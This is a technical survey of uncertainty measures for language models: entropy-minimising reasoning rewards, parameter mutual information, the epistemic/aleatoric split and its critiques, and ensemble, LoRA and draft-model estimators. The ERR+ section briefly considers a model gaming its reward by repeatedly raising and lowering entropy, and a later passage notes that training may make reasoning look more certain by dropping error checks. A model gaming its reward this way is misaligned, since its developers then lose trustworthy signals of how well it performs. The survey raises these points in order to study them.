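Wei and colleagues compared these methods with PEAR, which rewards low average entropy during reasoning, and O1-Pruner, which rewards short responses without using entropy. The table gives the average accuracy and response length on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

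| Method | R1-distilled 7B: accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 8,500 | 74.0% | 8,900 |
| O1-Pruner | 66.9% | 4,800 | 76.3% | 4,000 |
| PEAR | 69.8% | 5,100 | 74.6% | 7,600 |
| ETR | 68.0% | 2,800 | 79.1% | 5,100 |
| InfoDensity | 72.2% | 4,500 | 78.1% | 4,200 |

Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from finishing within the token limit. The tests cut responses off at 16,384 tokens, and the original models often reached that limit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Wei and colleagues found that InfoDensity solved 27.6% of the problems this model had failed across the four benchmarks, and that in almost all of these cases the original had run out of tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding brevity alone produced most of the improvement. The remaining differences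 are small for benchmarks of this size. One more right answer on the 30-problem AIME 2024 raises the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

ERR+ rewards every fall in entropy from one token to the next, again only when the answer is right. It divides the total by the logarithm of the response's length, then uses a second phase of training to shorten the responses. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ERR+* that the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 63.0% to 68.4% in the best of four runs. The average across the four runs was 66.1%, compared with 64.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

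The method rewards falls in entropy without penalising rises, so a model could increase its reward by repeatedly becoming uncertain and then certain again. Jiang and colleagues looked for this by comparing the total rise in entropy with the total fall. The ratio stayed close to 1, but this was almost guaranteed, because the two totals differ only by the change in entropy from the first token to the last, which is tiny compared with a total fall of about 280 nats. They also found fewer switches between rising and falling entropy, but the responses had become shorter, and the number of switches per token barely changed, from about 0.44 to 0.46. We therefore can't tell from this check whether the model exploited the reward this way.

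Minimising entropy directly has had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues found that it left a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy unchanged on two mathematics competitions, at 80.0% and 43.3%, while cutting response length by more than half. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 38.3%. Maximising entropy instead produced responses close to the length limit and almost no right answers. When they kept the reward for falling entropy but removed the one for right answers, accuracy on the two competitions dropped to 65.0% and 23.3%.

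PEAR's results also vary between studies. Xiong and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on difficult mathematics, and the model's average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 77.2%. Jiang and colleagues used it to train the same model on easier school problems, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. The two studies used slightly different sets of tests.

### What a low reading shows after training

Before such training, low or falling token entropy can be a sign of a right answer because right and wrong chains tend to differ in this respect. Training changes that relationship because the rewards encourage low entropy in right chains but don't discourage it in wrong ones, which receive the same penalty whatever their entropy. The model also can't identify in advance which of its chains will be right, so it may learn to write with lower entropy on every question.

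Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and that 80% of the reasoning chains behind its correct answers have low entropy, compared with 20% of those behind its wrong answers. An answer with a low-entropy chain then has an 86% chance of being correct. After training, the model answers 65% of questions correctly, but 95% of both kinds of chain have low entropy. An answer with a low-entropy chain now has a 65% chance of being correct, which is the model's overall accuracy, so entropy no longer helps predict which answers are correct.

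Real training may not go this far, but it does change the entropy readings. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy tended to rise or stay level along their models' chains before training with ETR, and to fall afterward. This confirms that the models learned what the reward encouraged. Researchers would need to compare right and wrong chains again after training to learn whether a falling trend still distinguishes them.

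A model can also lower the entropy of its reasoning text by changing its wording. Directly minimising entropy produced far fewer words such as "wait", "but" and "check". Dropping those words did no harm if the checks they introduced never changed the answer. But if some of those checks had caught mistakes, the text now looks more certain because the model has stopped checking for errors.

Sampling several complete chains and counting only the final answers avoids the problem of wording, but training can still affect this measure. The entropy of the answers can't exceed the entropy of the full text, so a model that learned to write nearly the same chain every time would also give the same answer nearly every time, even when it was wrong.

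## What does mutual information between parameters and answer measure?

A model that gives the same answer every time has an answer entropy of zero. If its developer had trained another model on the same data with a different random seed, that model might have given a different answer, also every time. Measuring this kind of uncertainty requires treating the weights as unknown.

### A mixture of plausible models

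Bayesian statistics describes unknown weights with a posterior distribution, p(θ|D), which gives every set of weights θ a probability in light of the training data D. Each set of weights has its own answer distribution, p(y|x,θ). Averaging these distributions over the posterior gives a mixture:

p(y|x) = E_θ[ p(y|x,θ) ]

With uncertain weights, H(Y|X) is the entropy of this mixture, and H(Y|X,θ) is the entropy of a single model. The parameter mutual information is the expected fall in entropy from learning which weights are in use, so by definition

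H(Y|X) = E_θ[ H(Y|X,θ) ] + I(Y;θ|X)

Every term is also conditional on the training data, which the notation usually leaves out.

The same quantity measures how far the plausible models are from their mixture. For one question, the average KL divergence is

E_θ[ KL( p(·|x,θ) ‖ p(·|x) ) ] = E_θ[ Σ_y p(y|x,θ) ln p(y|x,θ) ] − Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x)

Averaging over θ turns p(y|x,θ) into p(y|x) in the last sum, so the right-hand side is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the models, which is the mutual information. It is zero only if all plausible models give the same answer distribution. Even a large difference between two sets of weights adds nothing to it if both give the same probabilities.

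Suppose there are two equally plausible models and two possible answers, A and B. In each row of the table, the mixture gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

| The two models | Entropy of the mixture | Average entropy of the models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give A and B 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One gives A 0.9, the other gives B 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| One is certain of A, the other of B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

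Knowing which of the two models is right would not help to predict the answer if both spread their probability evenly over the possible answers, but it would determine the answer if each put all its probability on a different one. With M equally plausible models, the mutual information can't exceed ln M, because it can't exceed the entropy of the choice among them.

### From choosing experiments to labelling uncertainty

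The measure began as a way to choose which data to collect. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much it should reduce the entropy of the unknown parameters. For a question x whose answer one could pay somebody to provide, that value is

H(θ|D) − E_y[ H(θ|D,x,y) ]

This is hard to compute for a large model because it requires the entropy of a distribution over all the weights, and a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that the expression is the mutual information between weights and answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can compute it from entropies over answers instead, as H(Y|x) − E_θ[H(Y|x,θ)].

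For the two models that give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information is the same whether it is calculated from the entropy over answers or the entropy over models. The models start out equally plausible, so the entropy over models is 0.69 nats. If the answer is A, the model that favoured A becomes 90% probable and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If the answer is B, the other model becomes 90% probable and the entropy falls by the same amount, so the expected fall is 0.37 nats.

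Houlsby and colleagues' method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), picks questions on which the mixture is uncertain but the individual models are confident. A method that picks questions by the entropy of the mixture gives all three rows of the table the same score, so it may waste labels on questions whose answers are random.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used the decomposition to divide the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions into aleatoric uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the models, and epistemic uncertainty, which is the mutual information. In two of three small active learning tests, choosing data by mutual information led to clearly better predictions than choosing it by total entropy. The predictions were about equally good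 in the third test, where the two scores ranked the data similarly.

Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information to choose data that would reduce uncertainty about the weights, while later researchers used it to describe uncertainty about the answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so both uses give the same number, but a good rule for choosing data isn't necessarily a good measure of a model's uncertainty.

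### One set of weights

A model with fixed weights always has zero parameter mutual information. The posterior puts all its probability on one set of weights, so the mixture is the model's own distribution and the divergence between them is zero. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the uncertainty of a learner committed to one model as purely aleatoric, because such a learner acts as if there were no doubt about the model.

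The output entropy of a deployed model can't reveal what the other plausible models would have answered. If the developer deploys one of the two models that are certain of different answers, its output entropy is zero, although the mutual information across the pair is 0.69 nats. If the deployed model is evenly split, the other models might be evenly split too, or each might be certain. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because every sample comes from the same weights. Sampling more reasoning can reveal the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, but not between the parameters and the answer.

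Estimating an epistemic term from one set of weights therefore requires further assumptions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) assumes that an answer's probability changes linearly with small changes in the weights, and that all weights are equally uncertain and independent of one another. The variance of the answer's probability across plausible models is then proportional to ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient g, which measures how sensitive the probability is to the weights. Computing ‖g‖² takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

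The constant of proportionality is unknown, so the score can rank questions but doesn't give an amount in nats. On small artificial problems, its rank correlation with careful estimates of the variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. With language models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, combining the epistemic score with an aleatoric term gave the highest average AUROC of the methods tested, but only 0.63. On trivia questions, the epistemic score performed close to chance.

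### Does it measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the decomposition but doubt that its parts measure what their names suggest. They list properties that good measures should have and argue that the entropy-based measures lack several of them. Their examples have two possible answers, so a model is described by the probability it gives to answer A.

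Wimmer and colleagues take complete ignorance about a question with two answers, A and B, to mean that every probability of A from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. They expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest in this case, but the mutual information is only 0.19 nats, while the average entropy of the models is 0.50 nats. Mutual information reaches its maximum, 0.69 nats, when the only plausible models are one certain of A and one certain of B, both equally plausible, even though a learner in that position already knows that the answer isn't random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

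**Mutual information can change when every model's probability shifts by the same amount, though it should not.** Two models that give A probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while two that give it 0.8 and 1, which are equally far apart, have 0.075 nats. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85. They report values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the shift does increase mutual information in their example, but by much less than they report.

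**Uncertainty should rise as the models' predictions spread apart.** In the strict version of this property, both epistemic and total uncertainty should rise when the plausible probabilities move further apart but their average stays the same. Total entropy violates this because it depends only on the average, so it is 0.69 nats in every row of the earlier table.

Wimmer and colleagues are wrong to say that mutual information violates this property too. Mutual information is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the models. Spreading the models without changing their average leaves the entropy of the mixture unchanged. It lowers the average entropy of the models, because each original model is an average of the ones that replace it, and an average of different distributions has higher entropy than those distributions have on average. Mutual information must therefore rise.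 In their example, two models at 0.45 and 0.95 are replaced by a uniform spread from 0 to 1. This moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so the property doesn't cover it, and mutual information still rises, from 0.17 to 0.19 nats. Several later papers repeat the claim, including the one by Grünefeld and colleagues.

The requirement that ignorance have the highest value is also incompatible with the strict rule about spreading. Suppose all probabilities are equally plausible, and each model that gives A probability p is then replaced with one that is certain of A with probability p and certain of B otherwise. The average stays the same but the models move apart, so epistemic uncertainty has to rise. This produces the pair of models certain of different answers, which must therefore have a higher value than complete ignorance. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic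 Uncertainty Quantification*, which shares several authors with the original critique, acknowledge that the requirement about ignorance is controversial.

The objection to moving the models also has a reasonable answer. A single B would refute a model that gives A probability 1, but a single answer can only slightly shift belief between models that give A probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If the aim is to find data that distinguishes the models, the pair that includes the model at 1 should have higher mutual information.

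### Do the two parts add up?

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that when a learner knows nothing about a coin, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures have the same maximum and total uncertainty is a sum, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even though the coin may well be fair. In their view, the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true randomness.

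The entropy decomposition avoids this contradiction by assigning the ignorant learner only 0.19 nats of epistemic uncertainty. The other 0.50 nats is the average randomness of all the coins the learner considers possible. The actual coin could have any entropy from 0 to 0.69 nats, so the average is neither an upper nor a lower limit on it. The average is only a guess about the actual coin's randomness, although the term "aleatoric uncertainty" suggests that it is a measurement.

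This matters in practice because the guess changes as the learner gets more data. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of two datasets, using either ten separately trained networks or a Laplace approximation, which samples weights around one trained network. In three of the four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, although the images were as noisy as before. When they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

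How the plausible weights were represented also affected the split. In a test on shapes unlike any in the training data, sampling around one network raised almost only the epistemic part, while using separately trained networks raised both parts. An epistemic value therefore depends on both the question and the method used to produce the set of models.

### Where the terms come from

A more recent defence derives the terms instead of testing them against a list of properties. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, start with a distribution r of the answers that actually occur. They draw a model from the posterior, draw an answer from that model and compute the answer's surprisal under r. The average is high if plausible models often give answers that hardly ever occur in reality. It splits into three parts:

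KL( p(·|x) ‖ r ) + I(Y;θ|X=x) + E_θ[ H(Y|X=x,θ) ]

The last two are the usual epistemic and aleatoric terms. The first measures the mismatch between the mixture and reality, and nobody can compute it without knowing r. If all plausible models are certain of the same wrong answer, the last two terms are zero and the first is infinite.

Replacing surprisal with squared error gives a decomposition based on variance. On this view, entropy and variance measures behave differently because they come from different penalties for error, and one should choose the penalty first. This explains where mutual information comes from, but it doesn't show that mutual information measures ignorance in the sense Wimmer and colleagues meant.

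Alamri and colleagues also show that the label "epistemic" depends on what the developer plans to deploy. If the developer will pick one of several models, the differences between them are uncertainty about that choice. If the developer will instead deploy the average of their predictions, the same differences become part of that single predictor's entropy, which researchers conventionally call aleatoric. The calculated value is the same in both cases. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise call the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty a modelling convention rather than something intrinsic to the data.

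### Variance, pairwise divergence and sets

The variance version treats each answer as a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability a model gives to answer A and p̄ is its average over models, the law of total variance says that

p̄(1 − p̄) = E_θ[ p(1 − p) ] + Var_θ(p)

The last term is the epistemic part. Sale and colleagues compute it separately for each possible answer, which shows which answers the models disagree about, and then add up the results. Variance doesn't change when all the models shift by the same amount, but *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) notes that it violates the requirement that ignorance give the highest value.

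The weakness of variance is that it nearly vanishes for rare answers. An answer with an average probability of 0.01 can't have a variance above 0.0099, however much the models disagree about it. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, show how mutual information corrects for this. When the models are close together,

I(Y;θ|X=x) ≈ ½ Σ_y Var_θ[ p(y|x,θ) ] / p(y|x)

Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to disagreement about rare answers. It also makes the value change when both models' probabilities shift by the same amount, which the paper defends as useful. For the pair at 0.4 and 0.6, the approximation gives 0.020 nats, which is almost exact. For the pair at 0.8 and 1, it gives 0.056 nats, while the true value is 0.075.

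They used the terms of this sum to decide which eye scans a classifier should pass to a doctor, a task where the rare, severe grades of disease matter most. Using the terms for those grades reduced a measure of missed severe cases by 35% compared with ordinary mutual information and by 56% compared with variance. Across their three tasks, how they represented uncertain weights mattered at least as much as which uncertainty measure they used.

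Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object to comparing each model with the mixture. The true model is supposed to be one of the plausible ones, and often none of them matches the mixture. If one is certain of A and the other of B, no plausible model gives 50/50. They propose comparing the models with each other:

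E_θ E_θ′[ KL( p(·|x,θ) ‖ p(·|x,θ′) ) ]

This equals the mutual information plus the average divergence of the mixture from the models. In tests on image classifiers, it detected unfamiliar or misleading images better than mutual information in seven of eight comparisons, with AUROC gains between 0.001 and 0.119, and slightly worse in the eighth. It is infinite if one model gives zero probability to an answer that another gives nonzero probability. It can also exceed the entropy of the answer. For the 0.9-against-0.1 pair it is 0.88 nats, while the maximum entropy for two answers is 0.69 nats.

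A different approach assigns no probabilities to the models and keeps only the set of plausible ones, called a credal set. The set usually includes all mixtures of its members. One measure that Shaker and Hüllermeier discuss is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. The table compares the four measures.

| Probabilities of A in the plausible models | Mutual information | Variance | Pairwise divergence | Entropy range |
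|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.50 |

Only the entropy range takes its maximum value under complete ignorance. It does so by ignoring how plausible each model is, so an implausible model in the set can raise it as much as a likely one. Mutual information has the clearest justification for choosing data to label, because it equals the information a label is expected to give about the weights. The choice of measure for describing how little a learner knows depends on which of these behaviours is acceptable.

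### Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

In Young's example of the hidden coin, the training data consists of fresh tosses, which give no information about the hidden result that the test question is about. If answers about the hidden coin are wrong 10% of the time, the two plausible models give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the mutual information is 0.37 nats. It stays the same however many fresh tosses the learner sees. Labelled answers about the hidden coin would reduce it quickly. Young proves that at most 0.6^k nats remain after k of them, so at most 0.006 remain after ten.

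Real training data might contain a few relevant examples. If one training answer in a thousand concerned the hidden coin, the learner would still have at least a quarter of the original 0.37 nats of uncertainty after about 780 examples. That uncertainty would eventually disappear, but a developer with a limited budget might see almost no change.

Young concludes that no classification can both equate epistemic uncertainty with mutual information and define it as the uncertainty that more training data removes. The contradiction disappears if "reducible" only means reducible by some data, but one then has to specify which data. Specifying the data matters for active learning, because a system that responds to high mutual information by collecting more of the same data could use its whole budget on new tosses.

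Observations can even raise the mutual information. Young shows that the expected fall from seeing an observation Z is

I(θ;Z|D) − I(θ;Z|Y,D)

The first term is the information the observation gives about the unknown θ. The second is the information it would still give about θ to someone who already knew the answer Y. Suppose that θ and Y are two independent, hidden fair coins, and that a sensor shows whether they match. Before the reading, knowing θ wouldn't help predict Y, so the 0.69 nats of uncertainty about Y are all aleatoric. After the reading, knowing θ would determine Y, so the total is still 0.69 nats, but it is all epistemic.

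When training data can't distinguish between the possible values of θ, the first term is zero, so more of that data can't lower the mutual information. In a simulation, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32. On average, more data can't increase the total entropy of the answer, so any expected rise in the epistemic part comes with at least as large a fall in the aleatoric part. The predictions needn't get worse, so Young's description of such data as harmful is too strong.

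Young turns this into a statistical test. If the mutual information falls significantly with more data, that data must carry some information about θ. The test made no errors in 20 trials on two artificial problems, but it needs a known list of possible values of θ and exact calculations for each. A flat curve doesn't rule out such information, because the mutual information may just be falling slowly.

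### What an ensemble's disagreement reflects

Nobody can average over the full posterior of a large network, so researchers usually train several networks from different random starting points and compute the mutual information across them. For language models, even a few full training runs are very expensive. Young proves that in two opposite situations, this ensemble estimate can depend on the training procedure instead of the epistemic term.

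In one situation, the disagreement collapses. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best possible prediction given the data, and no other prediction has an equally low training loss.
- With enough training, networks from almost all random starting points converge to that prediction.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is zero when all the networks agree.

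These assumptions suit networks that learn from many simulated tasks, each with its own hidden coin. A network without access to the hidden result minimises its average surprisal by giving heads and tails equal probability. With enough training, every member of the ensemble learns to do this, and the disagreement between them falls to zero. The ensemble then looks like the pair of undecided models, whereas a faithful sample of the possibilities would contain models at 0.9 and 0.1. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. The estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value was 0.368 throughout.

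The other situation is a model with more weights than training examples, so that many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Young analyses linear models that learn from noiseless data by gradient descent, starting from random weights with standard deviation α. Training adjusts only the directions in weight space that the examples constrain. In the other directions, the initial random values remain. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for a question x is therefore

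α² ‖P x‖²

where P x is the part of x that the training examples leave unconstrained. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² ‖P x‖². The ensemble is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², so doubling the initial scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

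This result concerns variance in linear models, and the collapse requires training to converge on a single best prediction. Most practical ensembles meet neither condition exactly, because training stops early and developers tune the initial scale for accuracy. The theorems therefore don't give the size of the error in a typical ensemble. An ensemble can sample faithfully from the posterior if its initial weights come from the right prior and training keeps each network anchored to its starting point, but ordinary training doesn't ensure either.

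## How can parameter mutual information be estimated for a large model?

Nobody can calculate the posterior over the weights of a large language model. Even if it were a bell curve, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ numbers to describe how every pair of weights varies together. Full training runs take too much compute to repeat many times, and even one set of weights can produce too many possible answers to list.

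Practical methods replace the posterior with a few models and measure how much the models disagree. The models can come from separate training runs, from small additions to one trained model, or from random changes to its weights. The meaning of the result depends on where the models come from.

### The ensemble estimator

Suppose S models give a question the answer distributions p₁ to p_S, and p̄ is their average. The estimate is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

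Î = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s)

An estimate from only a few models is too low on average. Suppose half of all plausible models are certain of A and the other half are certain of B, so the true mutual information is 0.69 nats. Two models drawn at random agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and otherwise the estimate is 0.69 nats. The average estimate is 0.35 nats, half the true value.

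*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) multiplies such estimates by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of models. With two models in the example, this doubles the average to the correct value, 0.69 nats, but each individual estimate becomes either 0 or 1.39, and 1.39 is impossible for a question with two answers. With three models, the correction raises the average from 0.48 to 0.72, which is slightly too high, because the correction is only accurate when the models' predictions are close together. It therefore suits averages over many questions but can be badly wrong for a single question.

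Estimating the entropies from sampled answers causes the opposite error. Suppose two identical models answer "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Rome" with probability 0.1, so the mutual information is zero. With five samples from each, the estimated entropy of a single model is 0.22 nats on average, while the estimate from all ten samples is 0.27, because a larger sample is less likely to miss the rarer answer. The difference of 0.05 nats looks like disagreement between the models but comes entirely from the sample sizes. Computing the pooled entropy from a random five of the ten samples would remove this difference in this example.

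### Tokens or whole answers?

One can measure disagreement about whole answers or about each next token. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked out both versions for translation and speech recognition. To estimate the answer-level value, one picks a model at random, samples an answer y from it, and calculates

ln [ p(y|x,θ) / p̄(y|x) ]

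The average over many draws is the mutual information. Every model has to score every sampled answer to find p̄(y|x). Malinin and Gales wanted an estimate that needed no computation beyond generating the ensemble's ordinary output, so they also averaged the token-level mutual information along that output. They note that this average does not converge to the answer-level value as the number of samples grows.

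Suppose one model gives all its probability to "New York" as the location of a company's head office, and another gives all its probability to "Los Angeles". If the models are weighted equally, the answer-level mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it comes from the first token. But if the second model had to continue from "New", it might give all its probability to "Orleans". The token-level calculation still weights the models equally after "New", so it adds another 0.69 nats there, even though only the first model would have produced that word. If both models continue "Los" with "Angeles", the token values add up to 1.04 nats on average, which is more than the maximum of ln 2 for two models. To get the correct total from the chain rule, one must reweight the models at each token by the probability they gave to the text so far.

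Token-level disagreement, like token entropy, can concern wording rather than the answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) scores each output by its average mutual information over the 7% of tokens where that value is highest. Such a score may rank outputs well, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the answer in nats. For a model that reasons before answering, it is safer to sample complete chains from each member of the ensemble and count the final answers. With five members and ten chains each, that takes 50 chains per question.

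### Training several models

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to repeat the whole training with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. Running S models also takes S times the computation of running one. A few research groups have released such sets of language models. The largest set that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used, from the Delphi family, has three models with 9.7 billion parameters each.

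Varying only the seed leaves out the uncertainty from training on one particular set of examples. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, include this uncertainty by using the bootstrap. They give every training example a random weight, train a model on the reweighted data, repeat with new weights, and apply the ensemble estimator to the resulting models.

They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true mutual information approaches 1 as the number of training examples, n, grows. For large n, both are close to

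(1/2n) Σ_y σ_y² / p(y|x)

where σ_y²/n is the variance of the estimated probability of answer y. For a coin with an unknown bias this comes to 1/(2n), or 0.01 nats after 50 tosses and 0.005 after 100. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights matches reality exactly and that the data identify it, which Jain and Bates concede is doubtful for neural networks.

They tested the method on three sets of images and one of news articles. For three of these tasks, they trained ten models on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions, a total of 110 training runs. Reweighting the data caused 0.21 to 0.55 times as much variation as changing the seed. An ordinary ensemble, which varies only the seed, gave values 83% to 94% as large as the seed part of the bootstrap estimate and ranked the test examples similarly.

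Jain and Bates conclude that ordinary ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large datasets. But the proof that the estimate is correct assumes that each dataset has a single best set of weights and that training finds it, in which case the seed would make no difference. The proof therefore doesn't cover the variation due to the seed, which was the largest part of the estimate in the experiments. Young's theorems, described in the previous section, suggest that this variation may reflect the training procedure as much as missing knowledge. The only language model in the experiments was also tiny, with 14.5 million parameters.

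### Ensembles of adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes ensembles much cheaper. It leaves each large matrix of trained weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain about 66,000. Training changes only B and A, which form an adapter. Many adapters can share one copy of the original model.

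Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, trained five adapters for Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. Each had 3.4 million trainable weights, about 0.05% of the model's size. They penalized the size of the adapter update BA, which in Bayesian terms expresses a prior belief that the right weights are close to the pretrained ones. Because the answers were single letters, they could calculate the mutual information exactly for the five adapters, without sampling answers.

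Balabanov and Linander tested whether mutual information was higher for questions unlike those in the training data. For adapters trained on common-sense questions, it was higher, though the AUROC was not close to 1. For adapters trained on science and mathematics questions, the AUROC was below 0.5, because these adapters disagreed more about new questions from their own subject than about social science or common sense. Balabanov and Linander suggest that science and mathematics are harder for the model. If so, high mutual information doesn't show that a question is unfamiliar.

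Low mutual information doesn't show that the model knows the subject. When the five adapters trained on common sense got science and mathematics questions wrong, they often had high entropy but low mutual information, which means they were unsure in much the same way. The decomposition counts this as aleatoric uncertainty, although each question has one right answer. Balabanov and Linander accept that result and say that a model's uncertainty about the square root of 123,456,789 is also aleatoric, because a network of that design might be unable to find the answer no matter how long it trained.

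Other methods learn a distribution over adapter weights from a single training run. Variational methods adjust the centre and spread of the distribution during training, while a Laplace approximation estimates the spread afterwards from the shape of the loss around the trained adapter. Both methods then sample several adapters from the distribution and compare their predictions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that its method took 1.23 times as long to train as a single adapter and used almost no extra memory. An older variational method took 4.19 times as long, and an ensemble needed about three times the memory.

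The methods also differ in what they measure. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes one of the two adapter matrices random and splits the variance of the predictions instead of their entropy. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) trains a curve through the space of adapter weights and calculates the mutual information between the answer and the position on the curve. Each method adds its adapters to a single set of pretrained weights, so none measures uncertainty about those weights.

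### Small draft models

Some systems speed up a large model by having a small draft model propose several tokens at a time for the large model to check. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use such draft models in place of an ensemble of large ones. They trained six 3-billion-parameter drafts to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each draft was trained on a different part of the large model's answers to school word problems.

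If q_k is the distribution of draft k, q̄ the average of the drafts, and p̄ the average over plausible versions of the large model, their estimate is

E_k KL(q_k‖p̄) = E_k KL(q_k‖q̄) + KL(q̄‖p̄)

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of draft model. The second is the gap between the draft models and the large model. p̄ comes from another model, trained to imitate the average of several versions of the large model.

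The equation is exact, but its result equals the large model's mutual information only if the drafts vary in the same way as plausible versions of that model. Suppose every plausible version gives A a probability of 0.9, so the true mutual information is zero. If the drafts are less capable and all give A a probability of 0.7, the estimate is 0.15 nats, entirely because of the difference in ability.

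Park and colleagues compared their estimates with a reference value for the large model. Training the drafts on separate data reduced the typical error from 0.327 to 0.204 and raised the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.92. But the reference came from three copies of one 8-billion-parameter model with random noise added to their weights. When the noise is small, doubling its scale roughly quadruples the mutual information, so the reference depends on how much noise the researchers chose to add. The drafts learned to reproduce the effect of that noise.

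Training the drafts did not help detect wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones and 0.782 for an existing method that adds noise to the large model itself. The amount of computation was also similar, since running six 3-billion-parameter drafts and one 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.08 times as much as running the large model three times. Drafts with 1 billion parameters reduced this to 0.58 times, with an AUROC of 0.778. Park and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, which would be true only for a system already running all six drafts for speed.

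### Errors that every model shares

If all the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, their disagreement can't reveal it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a language model's error goes unnoticed for this reason. They start from the loss L, which is the model's cross-entropy on real text. It consists of the text's own entropy E, called the irreducible loss, and a reducible part. For a calibrated model, they show that

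L − E = I(Y;X|q)

where X is the preceding text, Y is the next token and q is the model's prediction. The right-hand side is the information that the text contains about the next token and the model fails to use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat this as the model's epistemic uncertainty. Calibration was a reasonable assumption for the base models they studied, since adjusting the predictions of 45 public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%. The equation would not hold for models that become overconfident through later training.

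They then divide the reducible loss of an average member of the ensemble into two parts:

average loss − E = (average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

The pooled loss is the loss after combining the members' predictions by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling. The first part is how much combining the predictions reduces the loss. It is zero if all the members agree, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it visible. The other part is the error that remains after combining, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

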